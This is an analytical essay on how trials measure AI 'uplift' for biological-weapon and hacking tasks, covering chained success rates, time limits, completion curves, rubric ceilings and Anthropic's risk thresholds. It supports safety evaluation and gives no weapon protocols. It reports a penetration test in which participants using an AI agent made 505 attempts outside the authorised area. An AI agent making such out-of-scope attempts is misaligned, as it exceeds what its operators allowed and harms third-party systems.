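Cost is one reason most studies use written tasks. Luca Righetti, who helped to run the laboratory trial, says in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. He puts the virology troubleshooting test at about $0.4 million but LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, so written tests are not always cheaper to create. They are much cheaper to repeat, but Righetti points out that models now beat most such tests within months, after which repeating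 them reveals little about whether a model is safe.

### Why gains disappear along a chain

An attack, like the core sequence, requires a person to complete every step. The chance of completing them all is the chance of completing the first, multiplied by the chance that someone who completed the first also completes the second, and so on. In this invented example, AI helps considerably with three of the four steps but not at all with the hardest.

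| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 80% | 95% |
| Step 2 | 70% | 90% |
| Step 3 | 60% | 85% |
| Passed steps 1 to 3 | 34% | 73% |
| Step 4 | 5% | 5% |
| Passed all four | 1.7% | 3.6% |

The AI group is 39 percentage points ahead after three steps but only 2 points ahead after the fourth. In a trial with 76 people per group, about three people with AI and one without it would finish all four steps, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting the gain would take about 22 people per group after step 3 and more than 1,000 per group after step 4.

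The success ratio is still about 2.2, because the unchanged step divides out. Whether the gain has vanished therefore depends on the measure. The gain in percentage points is nearly zero, and a trial of ordinary size would not detect it, yet the AI still doubles the number of people who succeed. The gain would disappear completely only if step 4 were impossible with or without AI.

If AI raised the success rate on the fourth and hardest step from 5% to 20% and left the first three unchanged, the chance of finishing would rise from 1.7% to 6.7%, a larger gain than from all three improvements in the table combined. Averaging the gain per step makes these two cases look similar, or even makes the less dangerous one look more dangerous.

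The core sequence can be broken down in the same way. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the published rates imply how many people passed each combination of tasks:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed cell culture | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 | 1.25 |
| Of these, also produced the virus | 9 of 42 | 14 of 53 | 1.23 |
| Of these, also passed molecular cloning | 5 of 9 | 4 of 14 | 0.51 |
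| Passed all three | 5 of 76 | 4 of 77 | 0.79 |

The AI group was ahead until the last stage, molecular cloning, where the ratio was 0.51, and the three ratios multiply to 0.79. The 0.51 comes from only nine successes, so it could easily be luck. It could also be a side effect of the earlier gains. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start but not at later stages. If AI helped some weaker participants get through cell culture and virus production, more of the AI group who reached molecular cloning would have struggled with it.

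Multiplying success rates only works if each rate refers to people who passed the steps before it. Multiplying the control group's overall rates for virus production (11.8%) and molecular cloning (18.4%) gives 2.2% for passing all three core tasks, a third of the true 6.6%, because people who succeed at one laboratory task tend to succeed at others. For the same reason, a 1.42-fold gain per task does not become a 2.9-fold gain (1.42³) over three tasks. Researchers therefore can't estimate a whole attack by multiplying figures from separate studies of its parts.

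Even the full core sequence was easier than the project it represents. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified the cloning and let participants treat the tasks as separate exercises, so nobody had to use the product of one task in the next. These simplifications could make the measured uplift either larger or smaller than it would be in the real project. Finding suppliers and planning a project depend partly on knowledge, so AI might help there, but each extra step is also another chance to fail.

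### Other routes to the same harm

In his post for METR, Righetti says that the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. Other threats include teams of experts who use AI to design something new. *From Protocol to Pipette* adds a novice who designs an experiment with AI and leaves the work to trained staff or an automated commercial laboratory. The novice's lack of laboratory skill would then hardly matter, and the computer study's results would be more relevant than the laboratory trial's. Neither study tested this arrangement, which would also require someone to agree to do the work.

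A gain on one route can matter even if the others are unchanged, because attackers can choose which route to take. Suppose three routes lead to the same harm, with success rates of 3%, 2% and 1%, and AI raises only the last, to 10%. Trials of the first two would correctly find no uplift. But an attacker who picks the best route now has a 10% chance of success instead of 3%.

The best reply to this argument is that different routes often share a bottleneck. If every route includes a step that only 5% of novices can pass, and AI doesn't help with that step, no route can succeed more than 5% of the time, however much AI helps elsewhere. A trial of one route that included the shared step would therefore provide evidence about all of them. Righetti considers the laboratory trial informative about many threats, partly because AI models' scores on tests in different fields are highly correlated.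 That correlation is weaker support than it seems. Models that know more virology also tend to know more chemistry, but users who fail at one kind of practical work may still succeed at another.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Most respondents thought that success at the trial's tasks would correlate strongly with success at constructing a more demanding virus over several months. This supports the idea that laboratory projects of the same general kind share a bottleneck. These are only opinions, though, and the respondents had misjudged the trial itself. Their median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with forecasts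 of 30% and 40%.

The argument also requires researchers to know which step is the bottleneck. In the laboratory trial, the AI group did better at cell culture, a skill that many biology projects share. It did worse at molecular cloning, partly because the models made mistakes, so the next generation of models may remove that obstacle. A route that doesn't require the novice to do laboratory work would avoid both steps.

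Respondents to Parry and colleagues' survey seem to have allowed for other routes to an outbreak. After learning the trial's results, they sharply lowered their estimates of what novices could achieve in the laboratory. But their median estimate of the probability that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, accidentally or deliberately, fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

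## Success rates and completion times

If one attacker takes three weeks to break into a network and another takes an hour, both succeed, but defenders have much longer to notice the first. Researchers who study AI and hacking therefore often report speed as well as success. RAND's cyber trial reported an uplift of 18 percentage points in success rate and completion that was 2.2 times faster, and neither figure can substitute for the other.

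### The RAND trial

Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use AI. Participants had eight hours for challenges that involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws, including three end-to-end attack chains of differing difficulty. Those with AI access used the models as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

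On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains. Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times faster than those without it.

Neither the speed gains nor most of the estimates for completing a chain were statistically significant. If half of the 157 participants were novices, each novice group had about 39 people, and the 18-point rise from 20% to 38% would have a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 38 points. The interval around the technical participants' 5-point gain would be about as wide. The trial therefore gives little reason to believe that novices gained more than technical participants, and Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence for this limited.

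"2.2 times faster" normally means that people with AI took about 45% (1/2.2) as long as people without it, such as two hours instead of 4.4. The figure doesn't measure how many people finished.

### One speed-up, many success rates

Suppose AI makes everyone twice as fast at a task, so that a person who would have needed 16 hours needs eight. The success rate then depends on the time limit the researchers set. In this example, the success rates without AI are invented, and all but the last of the rates with AI follow from the doubling.

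| Time limit | Finished without AI | Finished with AI | Difference | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 4 hours | 15% | 40% | 25 points | 2.7 |
| 8 hours | 40% | 75% | 35 points | 1.9 |
| 16 hours | 75% | 95% | 20 points | 1.3 |
| 32 hours | 95% | 99% | 4 points | 1.04 |

The people, the task and the AI are the same in every row, but a team that allowed eight hours would report a large uplift in percentage points, and a team that allowed 32 hours would report almost none. The success ratio is highest with the shortest limit, so a team that used ratios could also disagree with one that used percentage points about the time limit at which AI helps most.

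Converting success rates into speed is no easier. A rise in the success rate from 20% to 38% could come from people who all finish in the first hour or all finish just before the deadline. To convert one figure into the other, we would need to know how finishing times are distributed, and that distribution would already give us both figures.

Time limits matter most when a task takes longer than the trial. Because hardly anyone finished RAND's harder chains in eight hours, the results can't tell us whether novices with a chatbot would have finished them in a month. (RAND's agents of 2026, which needed less than an hour for each challenge, would have scored the same with a one-hour limit as with an eight-hour one.)

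### Timing only the people who finish

The 2.2 figure also leaves out everyone who failed. In a hypothetical study, two groups of ten people have an eight-hour limit. Without AI, two people finish, in four hours each. With AI, two comparable people finish in three hours each, and three others who would otherwise have failed finish in seven hours each.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
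| Mean time among finishers | 4 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Mean time among all ten, counting eight hours for each failure | 7.2 hours | 6.7 hours |

AI increased the number of finishers from two to five and slowed nobody down, yet the mean time among finishers rose by 35%. The mean rose because the three extra finishers were slower than the original two, and they are included in the average only because AI helped them finish.

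Comparing mean times among finishers can also overstate the benefit of AI. Suppose the original two people still take four hours each with AI, while the three others paste the problem into a chatbot and have a working answer in half an hour. The mean falls from 4 hours to 1.9, and a report could say "2.1 times faster" although neither of the people who would have finished anyway finished any sooner. The mean can fall even when AI only does harm. If five people finish without AI, two in three hours and three in seven, and a chatbot's bad advice makes the three slower ones fail, the mean falls from 5.4 hours to 3, so the AI appears to make people 1.8 times faster.

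Random assignment makes the two whole groups comparable, but AI can change who finishes, so the finishers in the two groups are not comparable. In RAND's trial, AI seems to have given novices some of the skills or motivation to continue past the first questions. Some of the extra finishers may have been slow, which would make the 2.2 figure understate the gain in speed, and others may have got quick answers from the model, which would make it overstate the gain.

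The same mistake can occur with measures other than time. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 40 people spend eight hours on a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. They paired the participants, mainly by experience, and gave one person in each pair, chosen at random, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The target had an outer zone anyone could reach from outside and internal networks behind it.

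People with the agent found weaknesses on an average of 5.70 machines or other assets, against 2.55 for people without it. But among those who got into the internal network, the averages were 7.77 with the agent and 8.00 without. Comparing only these people would make it look as if AI made no difference to how much they found. Almost all of the overall gain came from more people getting in, 13 of 20 with the agent against 3 of 20 without.

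### Counting the people who don't finish

The most informative remedy is a completion curve, a graph of the share of each group that has finished by each point in time. Readers can use it to find the success rate at any time limit. A team without room for a graph can give much of the same information by reporting success rates at three or four time limits, which it can choose before seeing the data.

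Another remedy is the restricted mean time. It is the average time to success when everyone who hasn't succeeded by the limit counts as having taken the full limit, so the 7.2 and 6.7 hours in the example above are restricted means. If T is the limit, F(T) the share who finish by then, and A the area under the completion curve up to T, then

restricted mean time = T − A

mean time among finishers = T − A / F(T)

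In the example, AI raises A from 0.8 to 1.3, so the restricted mean falls from 8 − 0.8 = 7.2 to 8 − 1.3 = 6.7. The second formula divides A by the success rate, F(T), which AI also raises, from 0.2 to 0.5. This more than cancels the improvement in A, so the gain appears as a loss.

For cell culture in their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues reported a restricted mean completion time, over a window of about 53 days, of 33.3 days with LLMs and 39.3 without, a gain of six days (95% interval 1 to 11). Half of the LLM group had succeeded by day 31 and half of the control group by day 45. The same results could therefore be reported as "six days" or "1.2 times faster" using the restricted means, or as "two weeks" or "1.5 times faster" using the medians.

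Hong and colleagues describe the AI group as achieving success about six days earlier, but a restricted mean also reflects how many people succeed, not only how soon. By a rough calculation from the success rates, at least half of the six days comes from more people succeeding, and the rest from people succeeding sooner. These are also calendar days. With one four-hour session each weekday, six of them amount to about 17 hours in the laboratory, during which participants worked on several tasks in parallel.

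The improvement in completion time was statistically significant, while the increase in the success rate (55.3% to 68.8%) narrowly missed significance. A pass on day 20 and a pass on day 50 count the same in a success rate, so the timing data contain more information. The timing result was exploratory, however, and was the only significant one of the six differences in restricted means that the team reported.

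Hong and colleagues counted people who dropped out as failures when calculating success rates, but treated them as "censored" in the completion curves, meaning that nobody knows when, or whether, they would have succeeded. The standard method for censored data, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, takes the share of remaining people who don't succeed at each step and multiplies these shares together. Suppose one person in ten succeeds on day 2, three leave on day 3, and one of the remaining six succeeds on day 4. The estimated share still unsuccessful is 9/10 × 5/6, or 75%, so the estimated success rate is 25%. Counting the dropouts as failures gives 20%, because two of the original ten succeeded.

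Not counting dropouts as failures assumes that they would have done as well as the people who stayed. This is often too optimistic, since people who are struggling have a good reason to leave. Counting dropouts as failures is more realistic for an attacker who may give up.

Restricted mean completion times are also uninformative when almost nobody finishes. For the full core sequence of laboratory tasks, they were 52.0 days with LLMs and 51.9 days without, out of a maximum of 53. Because completion rates were around 6%, even a doubling of success would barely have changed these means.

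Researchers can also report a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the people who are still working finish. If 3% of the remaining control participants and 6% of the remaining AI participants finish in the next hour, the hazard ratio is about 2. If the ratio, h, stays the same throughout,

1 − F₁(t) = (1 − F₀(t))^h

where F₀ and F₁ are the shares of the control group and the AI group that have finished by time t. With a control rate of 20% at eight hours and a hazard ratio of 2.2, the AI group's rate would be 39%. That is a gain of 19 points, temptingly close to RAND's 18, but RAND's 2.2 compares finishers' times and is not a hazard ratio.

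Suppose that people in this example finish at a steady rate, with about 2.8% of the remaining control participants finishing each hour. With no time limit, AI would cut the average time from 36 hours to 16, a 2.2-fold speed-up. Among people who finish within eight hours, the average would fall only from 3.9 hours to 3.7. The limit excludes every slow success from both groups, so most of the speed-up appears in the success rate rather than in the finishers' times.

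A single hazard ratio is misleading if the advantage from AI changes over time, which it often will. AI may help the most able novices finish early, so that people who would never finish make up a growing share of those still working in the AI group. The hazard ratio then falls, even if the AI remains just as useful to any given person. A completion curve would show this change.

### What other cyber studies report

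Yu and colleagues report no speeds at all, because everyone worked for the same eight hours. They scored each finding from 1 to 8 points by severity. Depending on the measure, the same experiment shows quite different gains:

- assets with at least one finding: 2.2 times as many
- mean score: 66 against 27, or 2.5 times as high
- mean number of findings: 15.3 against 5.6, or 2.7 times as many
- share of people who reached the internal network: 65% against 15%, or 4.3 times as large
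- median number of findings: 14 against 2, or 7 times as many

The 2.2 in this list has nothing to do with RAND's 2.2. The choice of measure even decides whether the people added anything to the AI. When the researchers ran the same agent by itself, it scored 76, higher than the average person using it, but it never reached the internal network. This was a single run, so another might have gone differently. Still, if the harm depends on getting inside, a score that rewards many small findings is the wrong one to quote. (The highest score of all, 158, went to someone working without AI.)

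The AI users also made 505 attempts on targets outside the authorised area, compared with 8 in the other group. These attempts are violations in a professional test, but criminals have no authorised area, so the study's scope rules may have held the AI group back compared with real attackers using AI.

Figures from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour Hack The Box competition in which teams chose whether to enter with AI agents, vary even more. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of AI teams and 46% of human-only teams completed at least one challenge, a ratio of 1.6. MSP Channel's *AI vs. human* repeats the overall solve-rate ratio of 3.2 and adds that AI teams generated 1.4 times the output overall and up to 4.1 times among elite teams.

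The output figures appear to measure speed, since MSP Channel cites them as evidence that AI teams completed tasks faster. A team that works four times as fast produces four times the output only if it never runs out of challenges it can solve, and NeuroGrid had 36 challenges. The overall figure of 1.4 also makes little sense as output. If AI teams solved 3.2 times as large a share of the same challenges in the same 72 hours, they should have had about 3.2 times the output.

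These percentages also exclude teams that registered but never attempted a challenge, which were 23% of the AI teams and 28% of the human teams. If we count those teams as failures, the share that completed at least one challenge falls to about 56% for AI teams and 33% for human teams. Hack The Box's own report focuses mainly on speed, which makes sense for a company advising employers on productivity, but a success rate would be more useful to someone worried about new attackers.

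Some recent studies with human participants give no uplift estimate. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 competitors who used an AI assistant in a live contest, recorded their conversations with it and compared human results with those of autonomous agents. It had no comparison group working without AI. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) centres on one student new to such contests and also includes a survey of participants.

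| Study | How people came to use AI | Time allowed | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Assigned by the researchers | 8 hours | Completed chains, time among finishers |
| Yu and colleagues | Random within matched pairs | 8 hours | Severity score, findings, assets reached |
| NeuroGrid | Teams decided | 72 hours | Share of challenges solved, speed |
| *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* | All participants had it | A live contest | Conversation logs, surveys, agents' results |
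| *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* | No controlled comparison | Not a timed trial | Case study and survey |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes another measure in hours, the "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI can complete, expressed as the time a human expert would need. An AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in five minutes or in three hours, so a doubled horizon does not mean that the AI works twice as fast. It does not mean a twofold uplift either, because the measure involves no novices and no control group.

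### When speed adds to the harm

Speed matters most to attackers who make repeated attempts, such as a criminal who tries one company after another. Such an attacker cares about successes per hour of work, including the hours spent on failures. In the example with ten people per group, ten attempts without AI take 72 hours and bring two successes, while ten attempts with AI take 67 hours and bring five, so successes per hour rise 2.7-fold. This calculation needs both the success rate and the restricted mean time. The mean time among finishers can't be used because it leaves out the hours spent on failures.

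THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) covers research, released around that year's Black Hat security conference, that found AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the usual methods. A trial that measured only whether people could complete an attack might miss most of this change, because the attackers could already do so without AI.

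For someone planning a single biological attack with no deadline, whether the plan ever works matters far more than finishing six days sooner. Time can still affect the outcome, because a longer project takes more money and patience and carries a greater risk of being caught. If each week of preparation carries a 2% chance of discovery, a 20-week project has a 67% chance of going undetected and a 10-week project has an 82% chance. Halving the preparation time would then raise the chance of success by more than a fifth, even if the attacker became no more capable.

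Once a software company releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then exploit that flaw on any system where the fix hasn't been installed. Working faster therefore gives an attacker more targets, but how many more depends on how quickly users install the fix. Suppose an attacker needs ten days without AI and five with it. If users fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems each week, 37% are still exposed after ten days and 61% after five, so doubling the attacker's speed yields 1.6 times as many targets. If users fix half of them each day, 0.1% are still exposed after ten days and 3% after five, so the same speedup yields about 32 times as many targets, though the attacker reaches far fewer systems in total.

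Defenders therefore gain a lot by moving faster, whatever the attackers do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December, after two AI models solved AISI's hardest hacking exercise. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours.

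Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also speed up patching, which offence-only tests leave out. If AI halved both the attacker's ten days and the week it takes to patch half of the vulnerable systems, 37% of them would be exposed when the attack was ready, the same share as without AI. A trial of the attackers alone would still correctly show that AI had made them twice as fast.

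## Scoring scales, ceilings and floors

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. The company had said that a fivefold gain would create significant additional risk. A fivefold gain was impossible on this test, because the internet-only group earned a quarter of the marks and a perfect score would have been only four times that. The result therefore doesn't show that the model came about halfway to the risk threshold.

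### Why the ratio could not reach five

The trial had 8 to 10 people in each group. Deloitte, a consultancy, marked their plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divided each Claude group's score by the control group's and published success ratios of 1.70 and 2.53.

An average score can't exceed 100%, so if the control group scores p₀, the ratio of the AI group's score to the control group's can't exceed 1/p₀. With a control score of 25%, the limit is 4.

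| Control score | Highest possible ratio | AI score needed for a ratio of 2.8 | AI score needed for a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 14% | 25% |
| 10% | 10 | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 5 | 56% | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | 70% | impossible |
| 40% | 2.5 | impossible | impossible |

Anthropic's uplift figure for Opus 4 would have been smaller than the 4.16 that Gupta and colleagues list beside it, even if everyone using the model had written a flawless plan.

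Anthropic set two danger thresholds for the May trial: a "total uplift" of at least 5 or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. It considered the risk acceptable if uplift was 2.8 or less. If "raw uplift" means the gain in the average score, a gain of 0.8, or 80 points, was also out of reach, because a group that starts at 25% can gain at most 75 points.

However, "raw uplift" may just be a loose name for the AI group's score. Three months earlier, in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said it had decided in advance that an average score of 80% in the AI group would indicate dangerous capabilities. A group could reach that threshold, and if the control group scored 25%, the ratio of the two scores would be 3.2. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* welcomed such objective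 thresholds but asked why the company's safety policy left them out.

The fivefold line also has a reasonable origin. According to the Sonnet 3.7 card, it came from an analysis of total uplift in a "real-world" trial. Few people would succeed in such a trial without AI, so a fivefold rise, say from 0.1% to 0.5%, would be possible. Anthropic used the same line for its written test and called this conservative, because writing a plan doesn't require hands-on skill, access to materials or persistence. That argument supports the lower line, since a model that adds little on paper probably adds little in practice, but it doesn't support the upper one. A model that made real attackers ten times as likely to succeed could still show no more than a fourfold gain on this test.

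The mistake did no obvious harm in May 2025. Anthropic was mainly trying to rule the danger out, and the threshold for that was a ratio of 2.8, which a group could reach by averaging 70%. Opus 4 stayed below that threshold, but Anthropic judged the result too close to it and released the model with stronger protections as a precaution. However, the control groups in the earlier trials had averaged 24% and 27%, so Anthropic already had the numbers to show that a ratio of 5 would require an average above 100%.

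### The share of the gap that AI closes

One remedy is to ask how much of the available room the AI group gained. The normalised gain is

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

where p₁ is the AI group's score. For Opus 4 it is 0.38 / 0.75, or about 0.51, which means that the model closed half the gap between the control group's score and full marks. For Sonnet 4 it is 0.23. The highest possible value is 1 whatever the control group scores.

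Normalised gain has the opposite bias to the ratio. A rise from 90% to 95% gives 0.5, the same as a rise from 0% to 50%. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the score but gives only 0.01. Losses can also look enormous, as when a fall from 95% to 80% gives −3.

Both measures also depend on what else is in the rubric. Adding 25 marks to a 100-mark rubric can change the measured uplift, even if everybody earns the extra marks or nobody does.

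| Rubric | Control group | AI group | Difference | Ratio | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 marks | 25% | 63% | 38 points | 2.5 | 0.51 |
| With 25 marks that everybody earns | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| With 25 marks that nobody earns | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 | 0.38 |

Easy marks and impossible marks both shrink the percentage-point difference, even though the quality of the plans is the same from row to row. Of the other two measures, easy marks lower only the ratio and impossible marks lower only the normalised gain.

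### A new rubric for an old model

Something like this may have happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 for the model. Participants recruited through an outside company had averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic's own employees had averaged 27% and 57%. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that Deloitte's updated rubric put the same model's uplift at 1.53, which is about half the original gain.

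The choice of rubric even determines which of two models appears to help people more. Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 is higher than the earlier Sonnet's 1.53 under one rubric but lower than its 2.1 under another. A reader who compared the figures in each model's own system card would conclude that the newer Sonnet helped people less.

Anthropic published neither the rescored averages nor the changes to the rubric. A stricter rubric that cut every score by the same fraction would have left the ratio unchanged. Adding 25 marks that everybody earned would have raised the outside recruits' 24 and 50 to 49 and 75, a ratio of 1.53, but other changes could have produced the same ratio. Anthropic did rescore the old model, so that the May figures could be compared with one another.

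Graders can change a result even when the rubric stays the same. Anthropic has experts mark models' answers to 33 questions about biological weapons, and counts how many answers beat those of human specialists. Sonnet 3.7's count was 17 in its own system card and 18 in the next one. Anthropic considers this test unreliable because it depends on human grading.

If graders give everybody a few extra marks, the ratio between the groups' scores falls, but the difference stays the same as long as the same graders mark both groups. If the groups come from trials months apart, a change in how generously graders mark can be mistaken for a change in the AI. The best protection is to mix old and new plans and have graders mark them without knowing which is which. Anthropic's accounts of its 2025 trials don't mention blind grading or how often two graders agreed.

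Rubrics can also reward detail that doesn't make a plan more likely to work. On an automated virology test that Anthropic gives to models alone, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 in June 2026, below the 0.81 of the older Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the lower score to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earn marks, and doesn't believe the newer model is less capable. In a trial with people, a rubric like that could exaggerate uplift, because a chatbot makes it easy to write a longer plan that is no more likely to work.

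### What "± 13%" could mean

Anthropic gave the May scores as 25% ± 13%, 63% ± 13% and 42% ± 11% without defining the "±". It could be the standard deviation of the participants' scores, the standard error of the average (the typical size of its error), or half the width of a 95% confidence interval for the average. The table shows roughly what each reading implies for the gain over the control group, assuming nine people per group.

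| Meaning of "±" | 95% interval for Opus 4's 38-point gain | 95% interval for Sonnet 4's 17-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 26 to 50 | 6 to 28 |
| Half of a 95% interval | 20 to 56 | 0 to 34 |
| Standard error | 2 to 74 | −16 to 50 |

The last reading is very unlikely. With nine people, a standard error of 13 points means a standard deviation of 39, and scores averaging 25% could only vary that much if nearly everyone scored close to zero or full marks. The other two readings are plausible. Opus 4 clearly helped under either, but Sonnet 4's gain is solid under one and borderline under the other.

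The ratios have no published interval. Even if "±" means the standard deviation, which is the most favourable reading, the interval around 2.53 runs from about 1.75 to 3.6. That is too wide to show whether Opus 4 was above or below the 2.8 threshold.

In the Sonnet 3.7 trials, the "±" was 9 for both control groups but about 20 for both AI groups. If the groups were similar in size, scores varied much more among people who used the model than among those who didn't. In that case, the average gain of 26 points may include some participants who gained almost nothing and others who gained 50 points or more.

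### Better models and a lower ceiling

In November 2025, Anthropic published a trial with more expert participants, who had doctoral-level training. They wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus, and Deloitte again designed the rubric. For three models, Anthropic reported the AI group's score and its ratio to the control group's score, so dividing the score by the ratio gives the control score.

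| Model | AI group | Control group | Difference | Ratio | Highest possible ratio | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 10 points | 1.32 | 3.3 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 22 points | 1.82 | 3.7 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 33 points | 1.97 | 2.9 | 0.50 |

Opus 4.5 was only slightly more helpful than Opus 4 when measured by ratio, but its gain was about 50% larger in percentage points, and the difference in normalised gain was larger still. The ratios were close because the control group did better in the later trial, where everyone had four days instead of two. Anthropic rightly compared each AI group with a control group that had the same amount of time, but extra time can help both groups and still lower the ratio. For example, adding ten percentage points to both scores would turn 0.27 and 0.50 into 0.37 and 0.60,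 lowering the ratio from 1.8 to 1.6.

Opus 4 scored 2.53 in the earlier planning trial and 1.82 in this trial. The participants and the task were different, so neither figure is a correction of the other.

Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal. Opus 4.5's ratio was 1.97, and its group's average score was about 0.01 too low to pass that threshold. The group had ten people, so the ratio would have passed 2 if one of them had scored 0.1 higher. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is therefore too small to mean much.

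Tests given to models alone can also hit a ceiling, or "saturate". Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes how AI systems rapidly approached perfect scores on most of the published multiple-choice tests in this field. Anthropic uses the word "saturated" more broadly. It called a virology test with images saturated once Sonnet 3.7 had passed the human experts' average of 22%, although Mythos Preview scored only 57% on the same test a year later. The test could still show that one model was better than another, but it could no longer show that a model fell short of human experts.

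### When every plan fails

Every participant in the May 2025 trial made at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to make the plan fail. The trial produced a ratio of "2.53 times", but if Deloitte had counted only plans that would work, both groups would have scored zero. The difference would then have been zero and the ratio undefined. The same floor effect occurred in the cyber trials, on attack chains that almost nobody finished.

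Giving marks for partial progress keeps scores from bunching near zero, but a plan with high marks may still fail. In the Sonnet 3.7 trials, one Anthropic employee scored 91%, but even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

By April 2026, Anthropic was judging the virology trial by the number of critical failures in each protocol. The rubric had 96 points and 18 critical checkpoints, and failing any one checkpoint guaranteed that the protocol would not work. Twelve biologists used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, and six had only the internet. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. The best had two, no better than the best one written with the older Claude Opus 4.6. When the model worked as an agent without a biologist, it averaged 4.0 failures over five runs.

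Anthropic said it would consider an average below 1.8 failures notable. In November 2025 the threshold had been 4.5, which Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met. The company justified the stricter threshold on the grounds that the task concerned a known, published protocol, and it had said in November that it might revise the figure. The purpose of the trial had also changed. The earlier system card used it to judge whether a model could substantially help state weapons programmes. The later one used it to assess help with known biological weapons, for which Anthropic was already applying strong protections, so meeting the old threshold might have changed nothing. Still, a reader who sees only that both models missed the benchmark would not know that the threshold had changed.

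The two lines are further apart than they look. Suppose that every checkpoint is equally hard and that passing one has no bearing on passing another. If people fail an average of f checkpoints out of 18, the chance of a protocol with no critical failure is

(1 − f/18)¹⁸

| Average failures | Chance of no critical failure |
|---|---|
| 6.6 (Opus 4.6) | 0.03% |
| 4.5 (line in November 2025) | 0.6% |
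| 4.3 (Mythos Preview) | 0.7% |
| 1.8 (line in April 2026) | 15% |

On these assumptions, going from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview cuts failures by a third and multiplies the chance of a flawless protocol by 27. The assumptions are certainly too simple. If nobody could pass two of the checkpoints, the chance of a flawless protocol would be zero with either model. Even so, a count of failures, like a rubric score, can greatly understate or overstate a change in the chance of success.

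The new benchmark also leaves out the control group. If the biologists had averaged 1.5 failures with only the internet, an AI group with the same average would have met the benchmark with no uplift.

The text of the system card gives no average scores for this trial, so it is unclear whether Mythos Preview would have shown a smaller ratio than Opus 4.5. The averages in *Section 2* run from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the agent alone, so the biologists using Mythos Preview averaged at most 0.68, a ratio of at most 2.5. Their ratio would be below Opus 4.5's 1.97 only if they averaged less than 0.53. A larger ratio seems more likely, because they made fewer critical failures than the people who had used Opus 4.5 and averaged 0.67.

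But a larger ratio would be partly due to the control group's lower average score, which was 0.27 this time and 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial. The control group had six people, so if one of them had scored 0.3 higher, the average would have been 0.32 and the highest possible ratio would have dropped from 3.7 to 3.1.

### Trials without a ratio

Some of Anthropic's other exercises in 2026 had no control group. In April, ten biologists with doctoral-level training used Mythos Preview to develop a catastrophic scenario. Graders judged none of their plans to be both substantially uplifted and credibly executable. Anthropic would have considered even one such plan notable.

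A criterion based on the best plan avoids the floor, since one success is enough, but the result depends on how many people take part. If each participant has a 5% chance of producing such a plan, ten people have a 40% chance of producing at least one, and 50 people have a 92% chance. A developer could therefore make a model look safer by recruiting fewer people. The graders also had to judge for themselves how much of a plan was due to the AI.

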